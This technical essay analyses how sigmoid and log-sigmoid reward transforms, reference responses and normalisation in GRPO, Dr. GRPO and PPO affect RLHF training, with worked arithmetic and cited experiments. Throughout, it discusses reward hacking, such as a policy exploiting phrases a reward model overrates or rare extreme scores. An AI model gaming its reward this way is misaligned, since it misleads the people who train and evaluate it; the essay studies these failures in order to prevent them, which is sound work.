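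*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when raw scores have a heavy tail under the starting model, a model can reach any average score, however high, at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. A heavy tail means that the probability of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential. The model raises its average by producing extreme scores slightly more often. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t², raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 10 or more to the average, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Raising the chance of a score above one million to one in 100,000 adds at least as much, at a KL divergence of 0.00015. The KL penalty can't prevent this, and the theorem holds even if the high-scoring responses are no better than what the starting model usually writes.

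Under the sigmoid, the first of these changes can add at most 0.01 to the average reward, and the second at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. An upper limit is enough, so the log-sigmoid prevents it too. Kwa and colleagues also warn against applying a sigmoid to the average score, because rare extreme scores could still raise that average with almost no increase in KL divergence. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by transforming each response's score before averaging.

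It's unclear how often real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. Using the best of these in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. A bounded reward therefore guards against a failure that Kwa and colleagues didn't find in these two models, though they caution that future reward models may have heavier-tailed errors.

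A bounded reward also limits how far the optimum can be from the starting model. The starting model is itself a candidate with zero KL divergence, so the optimum must do at least as well:

Suppose training maximizes the expected transformed reward u minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, and let π⋆ be the optimal policy. Since π₀ has zero divergence from itself, its objective value is E[u under π₀], and π⋆ must do at least as well, so E[u under π⋆] − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀) ≥ E[u under π₀]. Rearranging gives KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀) ≤ (E[u under π⋆] − E[u under π₀])/β. If u lies strictly between 0 and 1, as it does with the sigmoid transform, the difference in expected reward is less than 1, so the divergence is less than 1/β.

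*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) gives a similar limit, proportional to the largest possible reward, for a method that steers a model while it generates text. When the reference responses come from the starting model, the limit for the sigmoid is half as large, because the starting model's responses already beat them 50% of the time on average, which leaves only half the reward to gain.

With β = 0.005 the halved limit is still 100, too high to matter in practice. For comparison, the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − 1 + 1/n, according to a formula that Aminian and colleagues quote. That is about 4.3 for 191 samples, the most that Wang and colleagues used. The limit is more useful with a stronger penalty, falling to 5 at β = 0.1. Aminian and colleagues also give a limit that doesn't involve β. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2). A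 model at a KL divergence of 0.02 can therefore raise its predicted win rate by at most 10 percentage points, however extreme its scores.

The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so the same argument gives a weaker result. The optimal model's KL divergence from the starting model is at most the starting model's average value of −log σ(z), divided by β. This bound is about 0.69/β if the starting model's responses all tie with the reference response, and about 4/β if they all score four points below it. A higher-scoring reference response therefore allows the model to drift further from the starting model.

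## Which response should serve as the reference, and what if it is a bad one?

Both transforms take the centred score as input, so a response's reward depends as much on the reference response as on the response itself. Engineers centred scores before either transform existed, at first by subtracting the same number from all of them. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted the reward model's output so that the human-written summaries of Reddit posts in their dataset scored zero on average. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT, using example answers written by contractors.

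A single offset shifts the average score but doesn't remove the differences between prompts. Suppose the human answer scores 4 on one prompt and −4 on another. The average is already zero, so the offset changes nothing. A model that exactly matches the human answers gets the same two scores. This doesn't matter for the raw score, but the log-sigmoid would have a slope of 0.018 on the first prompt and 0.98 on the second, even though the model does equally well on both.

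The obvious reference response is the human answer to each prompt. This would probably have worked well in summarisation, because a typical comparison would be fairly close. Judges preferred a supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time, and preferred those of a much smaller model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. Most other tasks don't have human answers, so their reference responses have to come from somewhere else.

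Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, took them from the starting model. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes k responses to each training prompt and the reward model scores them. The training reward is then

u(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ),

with no sigmoid or logarithm applied afterwards. They call this a contrastive reward. A response that scores 7 on a prompt where the starting model averages 6 earns a reward of 1, and so does a response that scores −2 where the starting model averages −3.

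They trained Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, on Anthropic's dialogues, the Reddit summaries and a safety dataset from Peking University. GPT-4 compared the results with those of ordinary PPO, and three people decided the cases where it gave a tie or where its verdict changed when the responses were swapped. The contrastive reward's win rate against PPO exceeded its loss rate by 18 percentage points for harmlessness, 23 for helpfulness, 28 for summaries and 6 on the safety data.

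The direction of this result is consistent, but its size is uncertain. The Anthropic and Reddit comparisons used only about 100 prompts each. The helpfulness lead is 23 points in the main results but 18.5 in a later comparison that appears to use the same settings. On the Anthropic dialogues, one outside reward model scored the contrastive model above PPO on 54% of prompts, while another did so on 77%.

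### What centring does by itself

It is surprising that the contrastive reward helped at all, because subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. Shen and colleagues offer a theorem for the case where rewards are either 0 or 1. According to the theorem, the average contrastive reward is

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two scores differ) · (2p − 1),

where c₀ is the reward model's error rate on bad responses, c₁ is its error rate on good ones, and p is the share of responses that are truly good. They conclude that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable.

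The proof assumes that a good response is as likely as a bad one to get the same score as the baseline, which is often false. Suppose the response and the baseline come from the same model, 90% of its responses are good, and the reward model never makes a mistake. The average contrastive reward must then be zero, by symmetry, but the formula gives 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14, so the theorem doesn't explain the gains.

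Rescaling is a more likely explanation. Subtracting a baseline makes the rewards smaller, which Shen and colleagues compare to lowering the learning rate. To compensate, they multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the raw reward's running average to the contrastive reward's. This makes the reward larger relative to the KL penalty, by an amount that depends on the arbitrary level of the scores. If the raw reward averages 8 and the contrastive reward averages 1, the multiplier is 8, but adding 10 to every raw score would raise it to 18. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of centring.

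Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of their transform separately on the helpfulness task. Centring alone performed about as well as the raw score, as expected from the formula for the optimum. The log-sigmoid without centring performed worse than the raw score. Without centring, the reference score is effectively zero for every prompt, which may be far below the starting model's usual score on one prompt and far above it on another.

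Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern with bounded curves. They trained Gemma2-2B with the sigmoid and with the hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid (tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1). Both had higher win rates when applied to the centred score than to the raw score. The uncentred sigmoid also did much worse than PAR with a single reference response. So a saturating curve seems to need a reference for each prompt, and subtracting a reference score without applying the curve adds little.

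### Refusals, percentiles and samples

Wang and colleagues suggest that the reference score should represent a good response, be reachable by the model, and lie in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. Which scores meet these criteria depends on the task.

Canned refusals, which take almost no effort to produce, served as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer would beat it and both transforms would be nearly flat from the start.

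For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, which they estimated in four steps:

1. The starting model writes 64 responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for each prompt.
3. Two networks learn to predict these two numbers from the prompt alone.
4. The reference score is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation, about 1.04 for the 85th percentile.

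The last step assumes that the scores on each prompt are Gaussian. This can go wrong when the starting model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Suppose 80% of its responses to a prompt score 0 and 20% score 5. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the estimated 85th percentile is 3.1, while the true one is 5. A successful response then has a centred score of 1.9 instead of 0, and the slope of the log-sigmoid there is 0.13 instead of 0.5. Training would push much less towards the successful responses than Wang and colleagues intended.

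The number of samples also affects how accurate the reference is. Fu and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid with their own method, PAR, and calculated the 85th percentile directly from the mean and variance of the sampled reference scores. With ten samples, PAR's default, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.4 standard deviations for Gaussian scores. With 64 samples it is about 0.15, and the networks can reduce it further by pooling information from similar prompts.

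When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they lowered the references. They used the median for both in best-of-n sampling, then raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. They reasoned that satisfying both goals is hard enough to keep the model from saturating either reward too soon. They acknowledge that these choices are probably not optimal.

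With two rewards, the references act as weights. If a response scores one point above the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the slope of each log-sigmoid is 0.27. Raising the helpfulness reference by one point increases the helpfulness slope to 0.5, which makes another point of helpfulness worth almost twice as much as another point of harmlessness. Unlike a fixed weight, this ratio changes as the model improves.

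PAR uses ordinary samples as its reference responses, so it needs no percentile. These samples typically score near the middle of the starting model's range, which is an easier standard than the 85th percentile.

One can also compare a response with the model's whole distribution of scores. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, do this when the model is answering users, not during training. They generate a batch of responses and estimate the probability that a new response would score lower than the best so far. They use this estimate to decide whether a second batch is worth the compute and delay. Because the probability depends only on rank, they can use the same settings on prompts with very different ranges of scores.

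A single reference score in the middle of the distribution doesn't adjust for range in this way. Suppose the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. If the scores are Gaussian, a response one standard deviation above the mean scores higher than 84% of the model's responses on either prompt. With the mean as the reference score, its sigmoid reward is 0.99 on the first prompt and 0.62 on the second. PAR averages the sigmoid over many sampled references, which lowers the 0.99 to a little over 0.8 and so partly corrects for the wider range.

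### References that are too low or too high

Suppose a response scores 3 on a prompt where a typical reference scores 1. The table shows what happens with a different reference.

| Reference score | Centred score, z | Sigmoid reward | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope of the log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
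| 7 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

The sigmoid's slope falls to about a sixth of its usual value if the sampled reference is a poor one that scores −1, and more than doubles if it is a good one that scores 3. The response is the same in every row, so only the choice of reference causes these differences.

A reference response that scores too low flattens both transforms. The model then gains little from improving its answers to that prompt, so they may remain mediocre. At least it also gains little from exploiting the reward model.

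When the reference score is too high, the log-sigmoid behaves like the raw score, so the model still learns, but the discount on high scores doesn't begin until the response gets close to the reference. If reward hacking sets in at a score of 5 on this prompt, a reference score of 7 gives no protection against it. The sigmoid is nearly flat for scores far below the reference, so the model learns very little from the prompt.

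Using the 85th percentile as the reference, as Wang and colleagues do, is therefore riskier with the sigmoid than with the log-sigmoid. If the starting model's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 3, the 85th percentile is about 3.1 points above the mean. For a response with the mean score, the log-sigmoid's slope is 0.96, but the sigmoid's is only 0.04, about a sixth of its maximum.

A reference score can also be too high because the reward model overrates the reference. The starting model may occasionally write a poor response that scores 7, and accurately scored answers then seem much worse by comparison. Using several references limits the damage. If nine references score 1 and one scores 7, the slope of PAR's average for our response is 0.096, compared with 0.105 if all ten score 1. With ten references, one bad reference can change the reward by at most 0.1, however extreme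 its score. Shen and colleagues' average has no such limit, so overrating one reference by 50 points would lower the contrastive reward by 5 even with ten samples.

### Why one noisy reference may be enough

Fu and colleagues varied the number of references in PAR from one to ten and found similar reward model scores and win rates throughout training. This may be surprising, given how much a single reference can change the slope. But their test set had at most 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from extra references.

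Shen and colleagues came to a different conclusion about their contrastive reward. Its lead over PPO on helpfulness was 3 points with one baseline response, 15 with three and 18.5 with five, and they attribute the poor result with one to the noise in a single sample. The evidence for this is fairly weak. With about 100 prompts, the standard error of each lead is around 9 points, and the leads on harmlessness were 16, 12 and 18 points, with no clear trend. For summaries they report leads of 3, 15 and 28 points, but the first two would be deficits according to the win and loss percentages printed beside them. However, when an outside reward model scored the Anthropic dialogues, the win rate over PPO rose from 49% with one baseline response to 54% with five.

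One reference might be enough for PAR because, for any response, the expected value of σ(z) over randomly sampled references is the same with one reference as with ten. Both versions therefore have the same objective, and the extra references only reduce the noise.

Averaging more references can also reduce the noise only so far, because the model's own responses vary. At the start of training, the responses and the references come from the same model, so their scores have the same variance, v. The centred score then has variance 2v with one reference and 1.1v with the average of ten. While the sigmoid is close to a straight line, using ten references reduces the noise in each update roughly as much as using 1.8 times as many prompts.

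In the example from the table, suppose the reference is equally likely to score −1, 1 or 3, so the response's average reward is 0.79, and the critic has learned to predict this average. The advantage is then 0.19, 0.09 or −0.29, depending on the reference. In the third case, the update makes a good response less likely only because the reference was unusually strong. But the three advantages average to zero, so these errors cancel over many prompts.

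This works only if the errors are independent from one update to the next. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, each of about 33,000 prompts appeared once per epoch (one pass through the data), and most runs lasted one epoch. Wang and colleagues trained on roughly 22,000 helpfulness prompts for 20,000 steps, with 32 responses per step, so each prompt came up about 29 times. Any error in a prompt's stored reference score would have recurred each time. This makes their more careful estimate easier to justify and suggests the result with one reference may not carry over to long runs that reuse the same references.

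### Updating the reference, and what references cost

A reference from the starting model gets easier to beat as training goes on. Shen and colleagues propose repeating their procedure in rounds, using the model from one round to generate the baseline responses for the next, but they leave this for future work. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), whose method Fu and colleagues describe, update the baseline continuously. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average score of the others.

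For the raw score, a moving baseline of this kind reduces noise without changing what training aims for. Combining it with the sigmoid would have a larger effect. Suppose the model now scores four points above its starting level on some prompt. The sigmoid's slope is 0.018 if the reference comes from the starting model, but 0.25, about 14 times as steep, if the reference is a typical response from the current model.

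Whether this is desirable depends on where the four points came from. If the answers really have improved, a new reference lets the model keep learning. If the model has learned to use a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, a new reference restores the incentive to use it even more, because the new reference would probably contain the phrase too and the model would have to outscore it. The reward model's scores don't distinguish these two cases, so an engineer needs to check quality another way, such as with a separate judge, before updating the reference.

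References also take time to generate and score. If Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses for each of their 22,000 helpfulness prompts, the starting model generated about 1.4 million responses, more than twice the 640,000 that the model in training generated during a full run. In PAR, ten references for each of 33,000 prompts add 330,000 responses per epoch to the 33,000 from the model in training. Using a single reference per prompt reduces the extra responses to 33,000.

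Generating a response takes less compute than training on one, and Shen and colleagues generated their reference responses in advance so that training didn't have to wait. Engineers can also reuse references from a fixed starting model. Wang and colleagues trained helpfulness models with the log-sigmoid at eight KL weights, and a single set of reference scores could serve all eight. With a new reward model, engineers would have to score the stored responses again but not generate new ones. References from the current model can't be prepared in advance, but they add little compute in methods such as GRPO, which already sample and score several responses to each prompt.

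## When does saturation stop learning, and does the training algorithm undo it?

A language model learns about a prompt only from differences in reward between the responses it samples for that prompt. If ten sampled answers all get a reward of 0.98, or all get 0.02, no update can favour one over the others. The sigmoid can flatten rewards like this at both ends of its range, and the log-sigmoid can at the top. Whether this does any harm depends on how good the answers are and on the training algorithm, since some algorithms rescale the rewards before using them.

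### Why a flat reward gives no signal

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the average reward fastest. For a single prompt x, and leaving out the KL penalty, it is

∇E[u] = E[u(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)],

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in parameters that makes response y more likely. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own responses is zero, because probabilities add up to one and raising some must lower others. We can therefore subtract the average reward, ū, without changing the result:

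∇E[u] = E[(u(x, y) − ū) · ∇ log π(y|x)].

If every sampled response earns the average, the gradient is zero. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality extends this to rewards that are nearly equal:

‖∇E[u]‖ ≤ SD(u) · √E‖∇ log π(y|x)‖².

SD(u) is the standard deviation of the reward over the language model's responses to the prompt. The other factor depends on the model but not on the reward, so a transform that divides SD(u) by 50 also divides this upper limit on the gradient by 50.

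*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its reward is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. The standard deviation is taken over the model's own responses, so it can be small even when a much better response exists. For example, if one response in a thousand earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about 0.03.

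A saturated reward makes learning very slow but doesn't stop it. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a prompt, with centred scores of −5 and −3. The gap between them is 2 under the raw score and 0.041 under the sigmoid. Without a KL penalty, the model would need about 49 times as many small steps with the sigmoid to reach the same preference for the better response. The formula for the optimum doesn't show this slowdown. With β = 0.005, a gap of 0.041 still multiplies the odds of the better response by about 3,400 at the optimum, but a training run may stop long before it gets there.

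Razin and colleagues also looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of language tasks for reinforcement learning. According to their conference poster, three of its seven datasets had a considerable number of training prompts with a small standard deviation of reward, and training did little to raise the reward on those prompts. Common fixes such as a higher learning rate or sampling temperature did not help. One likely reason is that all prompts share one learning rate, so a rate high enough for these prompts would be far too high for the rest. The most promising remedy was supervised fine-tuning, which is already the usual first step.

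In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to reward models. They prove that a reward model that produces little variance in reward makes the training objective flat, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to very slow training. They also point out that the same reward model can produce high variance for one language model and low variance for another, so a benchmark that tests reward models on their own can't fully predict how useful they will be.

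This matters for the transforms because accuracy here means how often the reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly, and an increasing function doesn't change the ranking. Training on raw scores and training on their sigmoid could therefore proceed at very different speeds with the same reward model accuracy, especially on prompts where the responses score far from the reference.

More reward variance isn't always better, however. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that a reward model is oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses, and that a language model can learn to exploit those differences. On this view, equally good responses should all get the same reward.

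### Good answers, weak answers and easy references

Saturation is useful when the responses are already good. Suppose the user who asked for slides on VLSI gets four usable answers, with centred scores between 4.0 and 4.6. Such small differences probably reflect the reward model's quirks more than the quality of the slides. At a score of 4, the sigmoid is only 0.018 below its maximum. With β = 0.005, the KL penalty on a response reaches 0.018 once the model is about 36 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. This is a small shift for a response of several hundred tokens, so the penalty soon outweighs whatever the model could gain from a higher score.

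At the lower end of the sigmoid, the same flatness is harmful. If every answer to a difficult prompt scores between −5 and −3, the model most needs to learn which are better, but their rewards are all below 0.05. This is rare at the start of PAR training, when most centred scores are close to zero, but becomes more likely if training on other prompts makes the model worse at this one. Once its answers have fallen four points below the reference, small improvements barely raise the sigmoid reward, though they still raise the log-sigmoid reward substantially.

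An engineer can detect saturation among weak answers from the rewards alone, because the average sigmoid reward for the prompt is close to 0. An average close to 1 could mean that the answers are good, or that they are mediocre and the reference was too easy to beat. The engineer would need an outside judge to find out which.

### A curve that starts out flat

Fu and colleagues tested what happens when the reward is flat at the start. One of the curves they tried was a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right:

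u = σ(3(z − 3)).

This is the same as raising every reference score by three points and then tripling the centred score. The table compares its slope with the ordinary sigmoid's.

| Centred score, z | Slope of σ(z) | Slope of σ(3(z − 3)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

With the shifted curve, the model had lower win rates early in training and later hacked the reward. Fu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the small initial gradient, and the hacking to the abrupt rise and saturation that follow.

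The KL penalty makes the slow start worse. Raising a response's centred score from 0 to 1 increases the reward by 0.23 under the ordinary sigmoid but by only 0.0023 under the shifted curve. With β = 0.005, the penalty cancels the smaller gain once the model is 1.6 times as likely as the starting model to write the response. Under the shifted curve, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 0.5, about 4,000 times as much as one that scores 0, so early learning must depend on a few unusually high-scoring responses.

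The later hacking also makes sense given where the shifted curve is steep. The curve rises from 5% to 95% of its maximum between scores of 2 and 4, where the reward model predicts a win probability of 88–98%. Improvements in this range therefore raise the reward most, but the model's predictions become a poor guide to quality once they exceed 80%.

The result supports their principle that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. But the experiment changed both the position and the steepness of the curve, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A run with σ(z − 3) would have separated the two effects. That curve's slope at zero is 0.045, less than a fifth of the ordinary sigmoid's but more than 100 times that of the curve they tested.

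### A sigmoid without a reference

The other direct test comes from video generation. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, fine-tuned diffusion models, which generate a video by gradually removing noise. Supervised fine-tuning often makes these models produce videos in which almost nothing moves. To counter this, Ye and colleagues trained discriminator networks to tell real videos from generated ones by their motion, and used the networks' output as a reward.

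A discriminator outputs a logit, f, and σ(f) is its estimate of the probability that a video is real. Ye and colleagues compared f with σ(f) as the reward. In both cases they computed each generated video's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the generated videos in the batch, without dividing by the standard deviation. With the sigmoid, the advantages were almost identical and training effectively stalled, so they used the raw logits and clipped the advantages to a fixed range.

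The paper's main discussion has no figures for this comparison, but a made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the discriminator classifies four videos as generated with high confidence, giving them logits of −8, −7, −6 and −5.

| Logit | Advantage from raw logits | Advantage from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −1.5 | −0.0023 |
| −7 | −0.5 | −0.0017 |
| −6 | 0.5 | −0.0001 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 0.0041 |

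The sigmoid shrinks the spread by a factor of about 450. SHIFT's training loss also has a term for imitating real videos, which doesn't shrink with the advantages. With advantages this small, the method is close to plain supervised fine-tuning, which had reduced a measure of motion from 4.39 to 2.69 on the smaller of the paper's two models.

This is evidence against an uncentred sigmoid, but weaker evidence against PAR, which centres the scores before applying the sigmoid. Ye and colleagues subtracted the average afterwards, when the sigmoid had already removed most of the differences. Their final method is closer to PAR in this respect, because it first centres the logits, using the average of the current batch as the reference, and then limits how large the result can be.

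The test also depended on the scale of the rewards. Ye and colleagues divide the reward by a constant before computing advantages, and a smaller constant would have made the sigmoid's advantages larger. In their separate experiment with raw logits, a smaller constant sped up learning but made reward hacking worse. With a constant of 1, the reward on held-out data rose by 2.7 over nine epochs, compared with 0.5 for a constant of 100, but motion and appearance deteriorated in the later epochs. Scaling up the sigmoid might have restarted learning, but it couldn't have restored the even spacing of the logits.

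### How GRPO restores the differences

Ye and colleagues chose not to divide by the standard deviation, s. GRPO does divide by it, which changes what saturation can do. The advantage of response i in a group is

Aᵢ = (uᵢ − ū)/s.

(Implementations such as Fu and colleagues' add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.)

The following table applies this formula to three invented groups of four responses. The figures are arithmetic, not experimental results.

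| Centred scores | Advantages, raw score | Advantages, sigmoid | Advantages, log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.42, −0.35, 0.53, 1.25 | −1.43, −0.35, 0.53, 1.25 |
| −4.6, −4.4, −4.2, −4.0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.25, −0.53, 0.35, 1.42 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −1, 0, 1, 8 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −1.31, −0.46, 0.39, 1.38 | −1.50, −0.23, 0.55, 1.18 |

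In the first group, the sigmoid reduces the standard deviation about 74-fold, from 0.22 to 0.003. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so the advantages end up almost the same as with raw scores. The sigmoid is close to a straight line over the group's short range of scores, so it multiplies every difference between them by roughly the same number, and the division cancels that number. If we ignore the small constant in the denominator, moving all four responses ten points higher, where the sigmoid is about 20,000 times flatter, would change each advantage by at most 0.003.

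GRPO therefore undoes both kinds of saturation. In the second group, it restores a useful signal about weak answers, which the sigmoid had nearly erased. In the first, it restores differences between good answers that the transform was meant to discount. If those differences are random noise, they should largely cancel out over many updates. If they come from a phrase the reward model consistently overrates, the model learns to use the phrase about as quickly as it would have with raw scores.

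The transform has more effect when the scores in a group are far apart, as in the third row. The sigmoid reduces the advantage of the response that scores 8 from 1.70 to 1.38. It also raises the advantage of the response that scores 1 from −0.28 to 0.39, so training makes that response more likely instead of less. If the top response is like the aerospace nonsense, this is an improvement, because the model learns more from the best of the ordinary answers.

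GRPO already gives some protection against outliers, though. With four responses, no advantage can exceed √3 (about 1.73), however high the score. Raising the top score in the third group from 8 to 80 would increase its raw-score advantage only from 1.70 to 1.73. But the other three advantages would then all fall between −0.61 and −0.55, so the model would learn almost nothing about which of those answers is best. Under GRPO, the sigmoid mainly helps by preserving these distinctions when one response has an extreme score. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GRPO than with algorithms that use a critic.

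GRPO also removes most of the transform's influence on how much each prompt affects the update. The first and third groups have standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.27 under the sigmoid, but dividing by the standard deviation makes both 1. A prompt the model already answers well then affects the update about as much as one where its answers vary widely in quality. The limit of 1/β on the optimum's KL divergence no longer applies, because it requires a reward between 0 and 1. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty separately from the advantage, so dividing the first group's rewards by 0.003 makes them more than 300 times larger relative to the penalty.

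### Is the division worth keeping?

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Yin and colleagues show that the variance of reward within a prompt estimates the local curvature of the policy gradient, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own step size. Under an assumption they describe as mild, they prove that this converges faster than training without the division, and they confirm the effect on synthetic tasks and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A single learning rate can't make this kind of adjustment for the flat prompts that Razin and colleagues studied.

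But a larger step helps only if the small differences in reward contain useful information. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested this on maths problems whose answers a program marks right or wrong. They selected about 4,300 problems on which all eight answers sampled from the starting model were correct. When every answer in a group gets the same mark, the advantages are zero and GRPO has nothing to rescale.

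One remedy was to add two or three imaginary zero rewards to each group when calculating its average and standard deviation. With two zeros, eight correct answers each get an advantage of about 0.5. The update is no longer zero, but it pushes equally hard towards all eight answers, so it contains no information about which is better. Another remedy was to have the model write two wrong answers on purpose, so that the correct answers are compared with real wrong ones. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

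| Training on saturated problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Added reward model score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Added score for diversity | 28.0 | 35.1 |

Making the advantages larger without adding information helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one, while deliberately wrong answers helped both.

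The last two rows are the closest to what GRPO does with a saturated sigmoid. Yang and colleagues added a second score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the right-or-wrong mark. When all the answers in a group are correct, the mark adds nothing to the differences between their rewards and λ cancels in the division, so the second score alone determines the advantages, however small λ is. Scores from a reward model gave a modest gain over plain GRPO, while scores for how much the answers differed from one another made both models worse. The smaller gains are uncertain because results on individual benchmarks varied a lot. With the reward model score, for example, the larger model did 4.5 points better than plain GRPO on one year's AIME, a maths competition, and 6.7 points worse on the next year's.

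Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that magnifying small differences can help or hurt, depending on what causes them. In that experiment, a program had already confirmed that the answers were correct. A setup with a learned reward model and a sigmoid has no such check, and GRPO magnifies the same scores that the engineer wanted to discount.

### Dr. GRPO and PPO

Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, so its advantage is Aᵢ = uᵢ − ū (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Reward Hacking*). If each batch is used for only one update, Dr. GRPO reduces to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with the group average as its baseline (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay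 and Yearick (2026) describe the choice between the three methods as a choice about how to use the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards.

Whether to divide the advantages matters most when training covers many prompts, because the division changes how much each prompt contributes to updates of the shared parameters. For a single prompt, dividing every advantage by the same positive number changes the size of the update but not its direction. In a simplified model with one prompt and three possible actions, Li and colleagues found that GRPO, Dr. GRPO and an exact policy gradient all ended up choosing the same action.

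PPO usually normalises differently. Fu and colleagues' version rescales the advantages across a whole batch, which may contain many prompts. Suppose a batch consists of the first and third groups from the earlier example, and the critic correctly predicts the average reward of each. The next table shows the standard deviation of the advantages in each group, again calculated without the KL penalty.

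| Algorithm and reward | Good answers (4.0 to 4.6) | Mixed answers (−1 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, raw score | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, sigmoid | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO, raw score | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, sigmoid | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| PPO, raw score | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| PPO, sigmoid | 0.016 | 1.4 |

Under both Dr. GRPO and PPO, the sigmoid reduces the weight of the good answers relative to the mixed ones, raising the mixed-to-good ratio from 16 with raw scores to 90. Under Dr. GRPO, updates also shrink overall as more prompts saturate, but PPO's normalisation prevents this. If every prompt in a batch had answers scoring between 4.0 and 4.6, PPO would divide by the same 0.003 as GRPO and fully restore the differences.

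The KL penalty partly prevents this in PPO, because it is included in the rewards before normalisation. With β = 0.005, if the model makes one response e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the starting model did, and leaves another unchanged, their penalties differ by 0.005, which is more than the 0.003 standard deviation of the saturated rewards. Late in training, the penalty and the critic's errors could therefore account for most of the variation that PPO scales up, so the reward would have less influence even though the updates stayed large.

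### Ways to restore a useful slope

An engineer who finds that weak answers have saturated the sigmoid can divide the centred score by a temperature, T, before applying the curve:

u = σ(z/T).

The temperature T is unrelated to the temperature used to sample responses. With T = 4, the slope at z = −4 rises from 0.018 to 0.049, which helps weak answers. But the curve is symmetrical, so the slope at z = 4 rises by the same amount, which weakens the discount on high scores. At z = 0, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.06, which slows the start of training unless the algorithm rescales the rewards.

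A temperature also changes the meaning of the reward, since σ(z/T) is no longer the win probability that the reward model predicts. This could help if the reward model is overconfident, because a higher temperature moves its predictions towards 50%. Fu and colleagues included steeper sigmoids among their curves, equivalent to temperatures of 1/2 and 1/3, but they say it is still an open question how quickly the reward should rise and saturate.

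If the answers have saturated the curve because the reference was too easy to beat, raising the reference is a more direct fix. The shifted-curve experiment illustrates the danger of raising it before the model can produce responses that score close to it.

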